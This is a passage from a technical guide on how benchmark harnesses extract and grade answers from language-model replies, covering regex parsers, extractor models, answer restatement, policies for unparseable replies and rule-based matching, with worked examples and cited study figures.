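A harness may not notice a failed request, because providers sometimes send an error message with a status code that means success, as *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports. The harness may then pass the error message to the parser as if the model had written it. If the log includes the raw text, an evaluator can find these items and rerun only those. The evaluator's own settings can also cause errors. In an early run for *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), a strong model seemed to have become much worse because the researchers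 had set the length limit too low.

Faults are hardest to detect when the reply still looks complete. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that affected its Claude models in August and September of that year. One sent some requests to the wrong type of server, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or syntax errors into code. A third could make the software drop the most probable next token. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A benchmark run in those weeks could have contained damaged replies with normal lengths and no error messages, and re-scoring would have counted them as ordinary replies from the model.

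Model developers have begun to test for such faults directly. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents checks for companies that host the open-weight Kimi models. They first test whether a provider applies the settings in a request, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Only providers that pass go on to the benchmarks. These include AIME problems with long solutions, because some memory and precision faults don't appear in short replies.

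## How do parsers find the final answer, and when do they miss it?

A complete reply may give the answer in a box, in the middle of a sentence, or only as the text of an option. Most parsers search for it with *regular expressions* ("regex"), which are patterns that match text. In the pattern `answer is ([A-D])`, for example, `[A-D]` stands for any one capital letter from A to D, and the round brackets mark the part that the parser returns.

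### Parsing methods

The simplest parsers search for a fixed phrase. One pattern in the lm-evaluation-harness documentation is `The answer is (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)`, which returns any digits, full stops and commas after the phrase. Given "The answer is 18.", it returns "18." with the full stop, which would fail a strict string comparison with "18". The GSM8K example on the same page avoids this by requiring the match to end in a digit.

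Other parsers look for a marker specified in the request, such as four hash marks, a LaTeX box (`\boxed{18}`) or a line that begins with "ANSWER:". UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, a page of the Inspect documentation, lists a built-in parser for the "ANSWER:" line and another for LaTeX boxes.

A parser can also take the last number or option letter in a reply, whatever the wording around it, since conclusions usually come at the end. To save time, XTuner's GSM8K parser searches only the last 300 characters. A code comment describes this as a safe approximation for 300 tokens, but 300 characters of English are usually fewer than 100 tokens. The parser could therefore miss an answer that is followed by a long closing remark.

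If the request asked for JSON, the parser can read a named field, such as `"answer": "B"`. NVIDIA's evaluation software has one function that extracts JSON from a reply and another that checks its structure. A reply can pass the structure check even if the model put the wrong thing in the answer field.

Many parsers are *cascades*, which try several patterns in order and stop at the first match. For numerical questions, the parser in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) looks for a boxed number, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", then for a number at the end of the text. If none of these match, it takes the last number anywhere in the text.

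Language models can do the parsing too. Either a second model reads the reply and returns the answer, or the tested model gets its own reply back and restates its answer. Both methods require at least one more model call per item, but they don't depend on exact wording.

### One messy reply

Suppose the duck problem has the options A. 14, B. 18, C. 26 and D. 32, and the correct answer is B. A reasoning model first writes a block of reasoning: "After breakfast she has 13 eggs, and 13 × 2 = 26, so the answer is C. Wait, she also bakes with four, which leaves nine." Its final text is: "Janet sells nine eggs a day and makes `\boxed{18}` dollars. A common mistake is to forget the muffins and choose (C)."

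A person can easily see that the model chose 18, which is option B. None of these rules returns B:

| Rule | Text searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase: `answer is ([A-D])` | Whole reply | C, from the reasoning |
| Fixed phrase: `answer is ([A-D])` | Final text | Nothing |
| Box: `\\boxed\{(.+?)\}` | Final text | 18, the option's text instead of its letter |
| First standalone capital from A to D | Final text | A, from "A common mistake" |
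| Last standalone capital from A to D | Final text | C, from the warning about muffins |
| JSON field: `"answer": "([A-D])"` | Final text | Nothing |
| Cascade: boxed letter, then fixed phrase, then last capital | Final text | C, from the warning about muffins |

The box rule comes closest, because a further step could match 18 to option B. If the reasoning block is left out, the fixed-phrase rule no longer extracts a wrong answer but produces a parsing failure, which is at least visible. The failure isn't visible with the cascade, which takes the last capital letter as the answer when the fixed phrase is missing.

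*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows a real reply that is just as hard to parse. Qwen3-32B put the text of its chosen option inside a LaTeX box. A strict phrase rule found nothing, and a looser one took an answer from the reasoning block. A rule that takes the last single capital letter returned "C", which was a unit of measurement in the option's text. Only a rule that matches letters in brackets found the right option.

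### Where wrong extractions come from

If Inspect's pattern parser finds no match, it records the reason as an invalid response format. It doesn't flag answers it extracts incorrectly, so someone has to find those errors by reading replies or the parser's code.

Parsers often miss the final answer because they take the first match instead of the last. An example filter in lm-evaluation-harness' *custom metrics and filters* returns the first run of digits in a reply. For a worked solution to the duck problem, it would usually return 16, the number of eggs the ducks lay. It would also read 12.25 as 12 and 1,200 as 1. The parser in *EffGen* (2026) takes the first letter if the final answer contains several, so it would read "not A but B" as A. Jo and colleagues take the last match because models sometimes correct themselves.

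Parsers can pick the wrong answer because some option letters are also words. In *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026), the parser first looks for "Answer:" and a letter from A to D. If it finds none, it accepts any standalone option letter in upper or lower case, so the "a" in "there is a lesion" can count as option A. The official code for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, falls back on the last standalone capital from A to J, which can be the pronoun "I". *ABCD* (2026) replaces this fallback with a search for the full text of each option.

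Loose patterns can return part of a word. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), the last pattern in a cascade accepts any letter that follows "answer" or "correct" and a space. From "the correct option is B", it would return "o". This probably had little effect on the scores, because a language model also reads each reply and the study uses the regex result only when the model returns no answer.

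A question's wording can cause a parser to extract the wrong answer. When a question asks which statement is *not* correct, the model may discuss several correct statements before answering. Jo and colleagues point out that a rule looking for "the correct answer" can then extract one of those statements instead.

### Three parsers on the same replies

The cleanest measurement of a parser's effect is the GSM8K test by Verma, in which three parsers read the same 1,319 replies from Qwen3-8B.

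| Parser | Correct answers | Accuracy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% | Not described |
| Number after four hash marks | 1,159 | 87.87% | Missed answers that were not at the marker |
| Loose phrases, then last number | 720 | 54.59% | Took numbers from the working |

The loose parser looks for "answer is", "final answer" or an equals sign in a closing position, and takes the last number only if none of these patterns matches. So when the last-number parser was right and the loose parser was wrong, one of these patterns must have matched something else. This happened in at least 472 replies, more than a third of the total. Adding patterns can therefore lower a parser's accuracy, even if its fallback works well.

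Nobody labelled the answers by hand, so the experiment doesn't give the model's true accuracy. Verma also warns against treating the last-number rule as the best in general, and results from Jo and colleagues support the warning. When they tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K in its reasoning mode, lm-evaluation-harness's flexible rule, which also takes the last number, gave an accuracy of 19.3%, while a rule with a wide set of answer phrases gave 91.9%. Their prompts and settings differed from Verma's, so a parser that suits a model under one set-up may fail badly under another.

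### How a working classifier scored zero

A small mismatch in format can make a parser miss every correct answer. In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) trained a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, to classify entries in security logs. For each entry, the model writes several labelled fields, including threat type and severity. The parser searched for a field called "THREAT_TYPE", but the model wrote "Threat Type". Although the search ignored capitals, the space didn't match the underscore. The parser found no threat type in any of the 50 replies, so measured accuracy was 0%.

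A more tolerant parser gave 76% on the same replies. Accuracy on severity was 58% with both parsers, because "Severity" is a single word and the strict pattern could match it. Claude Sonnet scored 88% on threat type with the tolerant parser, so the small model was 12 points behind, but using its strict result would have put the gap at 88 points.

The field name explains the zero, but the tolerant parser made other changes that may also have contributed to the 76-point difference. It cut off repeated text and mapped detailed labels to 13 broad categories, so that "SQL Injection -- OS Command via SQLi" became "SQL INJECTION". Garware and Zisad attribute the whole difference to the field name, but they didn't measure how many of the 38 correct answers depended on this mapping, or how often it gave credit for a wrong label. The severity result doesn't help answer either question, since the four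 severity levels need hardly any mapping. Every category scored either 100% or 0%, which is another reason to check the mapping.

The strict parser was copied from their earlier study, which reported 68% for the same kind of model. Either the retrained model formats its replies differently or the copy isn't exact, so a parser that worked on one version of a model needs to be checked again on the next.

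### Models don't lose equally

Parser failures can change model rankings because they affect some models much more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, a regex parser failed on 97.6% of replies from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM model and on none from the 9-billion-parameter version. The failure rate also depends on the benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it was 0.1% on ARC-Challenge and 25.2% on the graduate-level GPQA. Some of these replies may have contained no answer, so the rates are upper limits on the parser's own errors.

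A regex works well for many models. In *ABCD*, the main patterns matched about 98% of most models' replies to MMLU-Pro, but they matched a smaller share of the other models' replies.

Parsing failures can also produce a false experimental result for a single model. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) studied what happens when models read or write compressed language. Several models seemed to become more accurate on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects when they wrote compressed replies. For one of them, Gemma-4-E4B, the parser found an answer in only 49.2% of ordinary replies. Unparsed replies counted as wrong, so the model's accuracy with ordinary replies could not exceed 49.2%. The parser's success rate was 38.7 percentage points higher on compressed replies, and this accounted for part of the apparent gain in accuracy.

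*CAVEWOMAN* does not report accuracy gains for combinations of model, dataset and condition where the parser found an answer in fewer than 95% of the ordinary replies. This excluded 45 of the 80 combinations. In the worst one, the parser found an answer in only 3.7% of Claude Sonnet's replies.

Jo and colleagues examined the effect on rankings. They ran five open-weight reasoning models on MMLU and applied five parsing rules, counting unparsed replies as wrong. Four of the rules work on ordinary replies, while the fifth needs an added instruction to put the letter in an answer field. The order of the three Qwen3 models depended on the method:

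| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict phrases such as "The answer is" | 8B | 32B | 14B |
| A letter in brackets, such as (B) | 8B | 14B | 32B |
| A wider set of answer phrases | 14B | 32B | 8B |
| The model restates its answer | 32B | 14B | 8B |

Under the first two rules, the smallest of the three models seemed the best. On GSM8K, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 85.1% under the harness's flexible rule, while Qwen3-32B scored 33.3%. When the models restated their answers, Qwen3-32B scored 95.0% and the DeepSeek model 91.1%.

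### Asking the model to restate its answer

In the method Jo and colleagues call Answer Regeneration, the harness sends the model the original question and the model's full reply, followed by "Answer:". Reasoning mode is off, so the model gives a short answer. For multiple-choice questions, the harness can then read the probabilities of the options, as in log-likelihood scoring. For other questions, it parses this short answer instead of the full reply.

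On MMLU, restating beat the best of the five rules for every model:

| Model | Best rule | Restated answer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% | 1.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.8% | 68.8% | 4.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 80.7% | 3.1 |

A parsing method can raise scores by crediting answers the model never gave, so a higher score doesn't prove that the parsing is better. To check for this, Jo and colleagues took 300 MMLU replies on which restating and the rules disagreed, and labelled by hand the answer each reply supported. Restating agreed with these labels far more often than the rules did.

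Restating can still add an answer that the reply didn't contain. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of replies reached the length limit or fell into repetition before the reasoning was finished. When such a reply goes back to the model with "Answer:" at the end, the model has to give an answer anyway. For Qwen3-32B, the best rule already got 37.1% of the unfinished replies right. Getting all the others right would add only about 1.8 points, so most of the five-point gain must come from finished replies. For the other four models, the same calculation gives a limit higher than the whole gain, so the published figures don't show how much of the gain came from reading finished replies correctly.

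Jo and colleagues also had models restate each other's answers. When Gemma 3 with one billion parameters restated Qwen3-32B's answers, Qwen3-32B scored 86.9%, almost the same as the 87.1% it scored when restating its own. Such a small model could hardly have solved the questions that well itself, so it must have taken most of the answers from the replies. But when Qwen3-32B restated the answers of R1-Llama-8B, a weaker model, R1-Llama-8B's score rose from 68.8% to 72.1%. The stronger model may have added its own knowledge, and Jo and colleagues recommend that the tested model restate its own answers.

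The method also takes more compute, because the model must process the question and the complete reasoning a second time. The restated answer can differ from one that the model had already stated clearly. Restating can also score lower than a rule. Qwen3-8B scored 91.1% on GSM8K after restating and 91.9% with the rule that has a wide set of answer phrases. When people checked GSM8K items on which the two methods disagreed, they found restating correct in 16.3% of cases and the rule correct in 6.1%, so neither was right on most of these items.

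### A second model as the extractor

A separate extractor model often gets the question and the options along with the reply, so that it can turn "18" into "B". The example prompt in FlagEvalMM, an evaluation program for models that handle images and text, tells the extractor to return the letter if the answer is a choice. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the extractor and limits its output to four tokens.

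Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, trained small models specifically for this task. They collected replies from more than ten models, labelled the answers with help from GPT-4 and human annotators, and used 26,900 examples for training. They then compared the extractors on 4,482 replies to tasks that had not appeared in the training data:

| Extractor | Correct extractions | Correct verdicts |
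|---|---|---|
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.18% | 97.61% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.42% | 97.48% |
| OpenCompass rules | 74.38% | 88.70% |
| GPT-4 | 69.57% | 84.20% (as a direct judge) |
| lm-evaluation-harness rules | 67.80% | 85.92% |
| UltraEval rules | 39.78% | 70.00% |

The accuracy of the regex rules depended heavily on the request. In a separate test set, lm-evaluation-harness's rules extracted 75.0% of the mathematical answers correctly when the prompts restricted the answer format. On different tasks without this restriction, they extracted 20.9% correctly. The choice of harness could also make a model appear to fail almost completely. Llama 3 8B scored 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2% on GSM8K under the rules of three harnesses.

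Verdicts were right more often than extractions because a parser can extract the wrong answer without changing the verdict. If a model wrongly answers C and the parser returns D, which is also wrong, the item is still correctly marked wrong. Checking only the final verdicts therefore overstates a parser's accuracy. Fewer extraction errors are hidden this way as models improve, because more replies are correct, and a faulty extraction from a correct reply usually produces a false negative.

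The comparison probably favours xFinder somewhat. Yu and colleagues wrote the rules for labelling the test replies and trained xFinder on examples labelled by the same rules, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. OpenCompass and UltraEval also covered only two of the four question types, though xFinder still did much better on those two.

*An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple word-matching rule beat the best of the small trained classifiers it tested. The rule picks the option with the largest share of its words in the reply, and treats a tie or no match as no valid answer. The classifiers were trained mostly on sentence templates with the options filled in, whereas xFinder learned from real replies, which may explain the different result. The test also left out replies on which the human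 annotators disagreed, so it provides little evidence about the most ambiguous ones.

### Errors of model extractors

A language model used as an extractor can write anything, whereas a regex can only return text from the reply. If the tested model compares options B and C but never chooses, the extractor may choose one. If the extractor is given the question, it may solve the problem and return its own answer, which raises weak models' scores most. The extractor may also miscopy a number or round it.

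Telling the extractor that it may return "no answer" helps with the undecided replies. Another protection is to require a quotation. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes how this works for a benchmark of measurements on medical images:

1. A strict regex looks for the answer between a pair of answer tags. If it finds one, that answer stands.
2. An extractor model, Gemma 4 31B, reads the reply without seeing the image or the correct measurement. It has to quote the sentence that contains the answer.
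3. A program searches for this quotation in the original reply.
4. If the quotation is there, the program reads the digits from it and ignores the extractor's own copy of the number.

The extractor therefore can't introduce a number that the tested model never wrote. It doesn't have the correct measurement, so it can't favor numbers close to it. Each recovered answer comes with a sentence that a person can check.

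The strict regex failed to parse 23.0% of 43,938 replies about the size of tumours and lesions, and the extractor reduced that share to 10.3%. For Llama-3.2-11B, the extractor raised the share of replies parsed on this task from 14.5% to 97.9%. MedVision calls these figures success rates, but they count every reply the pipeline could parse, whether or not the answer was accurate.

An extractor can quote a reply accurately but choose the wrong passage. In the messy duck reply, it could quote "13 × 2 = 26" from the reasoning, and the program would find that text in the reply and accept 26. The check is also less direct for multiple-choice questions. If the quotation contains "18" but not the letter B, the program needs another rule to match it to an option.

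When the regex finds an answer, MedVision never replaces it with the extractor's, so the regex's errors remain in the results. But the extractor processes every reply, so reviewers can start by checking those where the two disagree. The extractor's output can vary between runs, even with identical settings and hardware, because of small numerical differences in the software that runs the model. MedVision therefore advises researchers to publish the saved extractor output instead of expecting others to reproduce it.

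## Should an answer that cannot be parsed count as wrong?

Even a good parser finds no answer in some replies, so the harness needs a rule for how those replies affect the score. In one task of the cybersecurity benchmark CTI-Bench, the parser could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, and both were correct. The benchmark's code divides by only the number of replies it could parse, so Berriche and colleagues got a score of 100.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 items gave 0.2%. Gemma-4 scored 70.9% when they ran it again with standardised settings and used a language model to extract and judge the answers.

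### Is the format part of the task?

One reason to count an unparseable reply as wrong is that software may be unable to use it. A program that passes replies to a database can't use one with a misnamed field, even if a person would understand it. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), which tested models on life-cycle assessment, notes that deviations a human barely notices can matter more in data-processing software.

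Counting unparseable answers as wrong also stops a model from raising its accuracy by skipping difficult questions. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, marks refusals and unreadable replies as incorrect for this reason. Every model's accuracy is then calculated over the same number of questions.

The argument against counting unparseable answers as wrong is that a mathematics or knowledge score shouldn't also measure formatting. If a model solves a problem but doesn't put the answer in a box, its mathematics is still right. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks treated format compliance as something to evaluate. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), in which models sort documents into 16 categories, counts unparseable replies as errors but acknowledges that this mixes classification accuracy with instruction-following.

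Whether an answer that cannot be parsed should count as wrong depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the benchmark tests function calls or data extraction for another program, a malformed reply fails the task. If it tests medical knowledge, a malformed reply mostly shows that the evaluator couldn't measure that knowledge. Even in a test of formatting, the request has to state the format, and the parser has to accept every reply that follows that format.

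Evaluators can avoid much of the dispute by reporting format compliance and answer quality separately. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) gives the share of replies that followed the format, and then the quality of the answers after software had repaired the broken replies. In one set-up, 65% of the replies from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model were broken, compared with 42% from a 122-billion-parameter version and none from Gemma 4 31B. The most common fault was a wrong field name, such as "result" instead of "answers". Format compliance didn't track answer quality, so a combined score would have hidden whether a model was bad at following the format or at answering.

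*CAPITU* (2026), a test of instruction-following in Brazilian Portuguese, reports a strict and a loose accuracy. Strict accuracy grades the reply as written, while loose accuracy also accepts a reply that would pass without its first line, its last line or its markdown formatting. The difference between the two shows how many strict failures come from extra lines or formatting, such as a stray heading.

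### Five policies for a missing answer

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions. The parser can read 80 of Model A's replies, of which 60 are correct, and 98 of Model B's, of which 66 are correct. When the models retry the questions whose replies the parser could not read, A gets 9 of its 20 right and B gets 1 of its 2 right. A person who reads the original unparsed replies finds the correct option in 12 of A's and 1 of B's.

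| Policy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 60/100 = 60.0% | 66/100 = 66.0% |
| Exclude | 60/80 = 75.0% | 66/98 = 67.3% |
| Retry once, then count as wrong | 69/100 = 69.0% | 67/100 = 67.0% |
| Credit at chance (0.25 each) | 65/100 = 65.0% | 66.5/100 = 66.5% |
| Send to a person | 72/100 = 72.0% | 67/100 = 67.0% |

Model B is ahead if failures count as wrong or get chance credit, and Model A is ahead under the other three policies.

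One formula covers the policies that need no further reading or answering. If p is the share of replies the parser can read, a is the accuracy on those replies, and c is the credit for each unreadable one, the score is

$$S = p\,a + (1-p)\,c$$

Counting failures as wrong sets c to 0, and giving chance credit on questions with k options sets c to 1/k. Excluding failures gives a score of a, the same as setting c to a, so it assumes that the model did as well on the unreadable items as on the readable ones. For Model A, this would mean 15 correct answers among the 20 failures, but the person found only 12.

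A retry gives the model an extra attempt on some items. That is reasonable if the software that will use the model also retries, but the evaluator should report it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models update probabilities, samples an invalid reply once more and records the item as missing if the second reply is also invalid. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, doesn't retry. Two of Claude Sonnet 5.5's replies contained two JSON objects, the second correcting the first, and *AusClinBench* treats this as real model behaviour. It excludes unparseable replies from its scores but also reports that counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5 from 82.2% to 81.0% and Sonnet 5.5 from 74.3% to 73.7%.

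Retrying after a lost connection is easier to justify, because the model may never have had a chance to answer. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) counts a completed reply without a readable option as wrong in its ordinary multiple-choice accuracy, but leaves calls that never completed out of the denominator.

Chance credit scores a missing answer as a guess. It works only where guessing has a known success rate, and it gives partial marks even when the model refused to answer or repeated itself endlessly.

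Only reading the failed replies shows what they contain, though a sample may be enough. For *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of numerical values in Norwegian law, the AI coding agent Claude Code read 30 uninterpretable answers from each of three models without seeing the reference answers. All 30 from Claude Haiku 4.5 and all 30 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were refusals, so no parser could have found a value in them. But nine of the 30 from NB-Llama 8B gave a value in a format the scorer couldn't read. A more tolerant parser then interpreted 113 of the 604 answers from that model that had been uninterpretable.

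### Why exclusion biases the score

Excluding failures does little harm when there are very few. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, for example, left out only 71 of 102,048 replies. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) also excludes its failures, which made up 1.3% of replies. Of these, 47% contained contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% had other faults such as endless repetition. The paper justifies the exclusion by arguing that these are genuine model problems, but that seems like a reason to count them as wrong.

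Parsing failures are often more common on hard questions, as in the *BERT-as-a-Judge* comparison of ARC-Challenge and GPQA. Excluding them from a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions leaves an easier set. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of 50 easy questions and 40% of 50 hard ones, for a true accuracy of 65%. If the parser loses a random half of the replies to the hard questions, excluding them gives 55 correct out of 75, or 73.3%. Counting them as wrong gives 55%, which is too low.

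The gap between the two policies was much larger in a test by Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*. No verdict could be read for 75.6% of the hard items, compared with 42.5% of the others, leaving only 175 of 717 hard items readable. Accuracy on the hard items was 73.71% when failures were excluded and 17.99% when they were counted as wrong, and the true value lies somewhere between.

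Aarnes and Setty exclude parsing failures on one dataset but count them as errors on another, VitaminC. On VitaminC, the original Qwen3-8B model scored 90.96% and a version trained on that dataset scored 98.05%, an improvement of 7.1 points. But the original model scored 96.68% when only the replies the parser could read were counted, and the trained version had no parsing failures. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from giving a readable verdict, although the 96.68% is based on slightly fewer items.

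Long replies cause a similar bias because they are more likely to reach the length limit. In a pilot for *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), the limit cut off 49.6% of answers. One condition had 82.9% accuracy on complete answers but a reported accuracy of 63.6%. Raising the limit in steps reduced truncation from 80% to 50% and then to 31%, which suggests that harder problems produced longer replies. The share of cut-off answers also differed between conditions, so the paper discarded the pilot.

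*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) therefore compares a model with and without its thinking mode only if both produce readable answers at similar rates. Small differences in failure rates can also matter when the effect under study is small. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations, one model's failure rate was 4.74% when the request gave no hint of the user's identity and 2.37% when it included one of the test names.

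Researchers can check how much such differences matter by calculating bounds. For an ordinary accuracy score, counting every parsing failure as wrong gives the lowest possible value, and counting every one as correct gives the highest. In the worked example, this gives 60% to 80% for Model A and 66% to 68% for Model B, so the readable replies alone don't show which model is better. *AMEL* (2026) tests whether earlier messages sway a model's judgements. It calculates bounds by assigning the 7.09% of replies that were unreadable first in the way that most favours the effect, then in the way that most opposes it. Both extremes are unlikely, but a result that holds in both cases doesn't depend on how the unreadable replies are counted.

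### A language gap that depended on failed replies

Swastik R (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning*, tested eight models on 980 questions about images, in English and in machine translations into three Indo-Aryan languages (Hindi, Bengali and Marathi) and three Dravidian languages (Tamil, Telugu and Kannada). Aya-Vision-8B's accuracy fell by 15.2 percentage points from English to the Indo-Aryan languages and by 28.5 points from English to the Dravidian ones, a difference of 13.2 points before rounding.

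The main analysis counted unparseable replies as wrong. The parser accepted Latin letters for multiple-choice questions and numbers for the rest, but not option letters in Indian scripts or the text of an option. It could not parse 21.9% of Aya-Vision-8B's Indo-Aryan replies and 54.3% of its Dravidian ones. The table shows how the extra loss in Dravidian languages, in percentage points, changed with the policy for scoring unparseable replies.

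| How failures count | Aya-Vision-8B | Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 13.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Excluded | 4.5 | −0.5 | 4.4 |
| Credited at chance (0.284 each) | 4.1 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| All correct | −19.1 | −3.6 | 4.9 |

About two thirds of Aya-Vision-8B's gap disappears if failures are excluded or get chance credit. The failure rates differ by 32.4 points, so the formula gives a drop of 0.284 times 32.4, or 9.2 points, which is close to the actual drop from 13.2 to 4.1. The gap would be zero if 41% of the failed replies in both language families were correct. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's gap grows under the same scoring changes because the model failed slightly more often in the Indo-Aryan languages.

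Some gap is plausible for Aya-Vision-8B, since its developers list Hindi among its languages but none of the other five. But these results can't show how much worse it reasons in Dravidian languages until someone reads the failed replies, and Swastik R has published a procedure for that. The 13.2-point figure is still relevant to anyone who plans to use the model with the same parser.

### An accuracy gain from an almost empty baseline

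In one part of *CAVEWOMAN*, the study of compressed language, a program removes words such as articles and prepositions from the question before the model reads it. This seemed to raise Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, from 1.0% to 6.0%. Both figures are far below the 20% expected from guessing.

The parser found an answer in only 3.7% of the baseline replies, or about 45 of 1,221. The baseline prompt asked for an accurate and complete answer but didn't specify a format. In another part of the study, *CAVEWOMAN* asked the same model to reason step by step and end with a line beginning "Answer:", and the model scored 88.2% on the same questions.

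Changing the denominator wouldn't have fixed the baseline. Excluding the unparsed replies would give about 27%, and giving them chance credit would give about 20%. The useful options were to parse the saved replies with a better method or rerun the model with a clearer request. The study reports gains only when the baseline parse rate is at least 95%, which excludes this case. Smaller errors can remain, because a 95% parse rate can still lower a score by up to five points.

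### Inspect's policy

Inspect treats a failure differently depending on where it occurred:

- If the tested model's reply has no readable answer, the built-in graders that extract answers mark it incorrect. It stays in the denominator.
- If a grader model's output has no readable verdict, the item is *unscored*. Its value is NaN ("not a number"), and the average leaves it out.
- If the scoring code crashes, a service fails or a container dies, the harness records an error and the failing grader gives no score.

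The documentation gives an example with four items:

| Item | What happened | Value | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 | Incorrect answer | 0.0 | Yes |
| 3 | Scoring crashed | None | No |
| 4 | Grader's verdict was unreadable | NaN | No |

The accuracy is 1/2, because two items were scored and one was not. The log records the crash separately. By default, the first error stops the run, so the example assumes that the user has allowed the run to continue after errors. Another setting grades whatever the model produced before an error. With that setting, if item 3 had failed while the model was still working and its partial work was incorrect, the accuracy would be 1/3.

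Each score can also carry a reason:

| Recorded reason | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `invalid_response_format` | The model's reply didn't follow the required format |
| `refusal` | The model refused to answer |
| `no_response` | The model's reply was empty |
| `grader_failed` | The grader gave no usable verdict |
| `scoring_failed` | The scoring code gave no result |
| `excluded` | The evaluator removed the item afterwards |
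| `zeroed` | The evaluator gave the item zero afterwards |

These reasons let an evaluator report format failures separately from wrong answers, but they don't show whether the parser missed an answer that was there. A reply that clearly gives the right answer but lacks the expected pattern gets `invalid_response_format` and a zero, as does a reply with no answer.

Retries also depend on the kind of failure. If the user turns on retries for errors, the harness can rerun the whole item and get a new reply from the tested model. An unreadable grader verdict doesn't trigger a retry, but the evaluator can grade the saved log again.

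Leaving out a grader's unreadable verdicts avoids penalizing the tested model for the grader's failures, but it can bias the score if the grader fails more often on certain replies. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), 5.8% of 52,500 verdicts were unreadable, mostly because the smallest grader produced unreadable verdicts in 23% of its ratings. The choice of whether to count these verdicts as positive, count them as negative or leave them out changed a grader's measured error rate by at most 6.1 percentage points, and by less than two points for five of the seven graders.

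Some measures hide parsing failures. In *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge code, a small grader gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time but still did well on a measure of ranking agreement. The measure treated each unreadable verdict as a tie between the two candidates. The study recommends reporting the parse rate as well.

Inspect's count of unscored items can also leave out grading failures when the model answers each item more than once. Suppose it answers an item twice, and one attempt is correct but the grader's verdict on the other is unreadable. By default, Inspect gives the item an average of 1.0 and counts it as scored. The failure shows up only in the scores of the individual attempts.

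## How do rule-based graders decide that two answers match?

A *rule-based grader* uses fixed code to compare the parsed answer with the reference answer. It takes almost no compute to run, but it can match only the kinds of equivalent answers its programmers anticipated. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing such graders, recommends the narrowest rule that still accepts every valid answer. Stricter rules reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, and looser rules accept wrong answers that resemble the reference.

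### Five kinds of comparison

The table gives examples of both errors for five common rules.

| Rule | Correct answer it rejects | Wrong answer it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | 0.5 for 1/2 | None, if the reference is right |
| Normalized string | "USA" for "United States" | 35 for 3.5 |
| Word overlap | "He did it" for "guilty" | "Germany beat Brazil" for "Brazil beat Germany" |
| Numeric tolerance | 85.71 for 600/7 | 0 for Planck's constant |
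| Symbolic equivalence | 45° for π/4 | x(x + 1), when the question asks the model to expand it |

Exact string comparison works for option letters, because the parser has already reduced the reply to one of a few values. It is too strict for most other answers.

A rule-based grader can normalize answers to remove differences that shouldn't matter, then compare the strings. NVIDIA's sample code for questions with short text answers converts everything to lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and merges repeated spaces. These rules can also delete things that matter, turning "Hepatitis A" into "hepatitis", 3.5 into 35 and −5 into 5. This does little harm on trivia questions, but it makes the code a poor choice for numerical answers. The grader must also normalize the model's answer and the reference in the same way. DROP's grader failed to do this when it changed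 only the reference from "10" to "10.0". For names with several accepted forms, such as "USA", NVIDIA suggests storing the alternatives with the reference answer, because automatically replacing synonyms can make different answers match.

Word overlap, usually measured with the F1 score that DROP uses, gives partial credit. If the reference is "guilty" and the reply is "not guilty", F1 is 0.67, although the reply means the opposite. The measure also ignores word order, so the wrong football result in the table gets full marks.

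Graders that use numeric tolerance convert both answers to numbers and accept a small difference. NVIDIA's sample code uses a standard Python function that accepts an answer a for a reference r if

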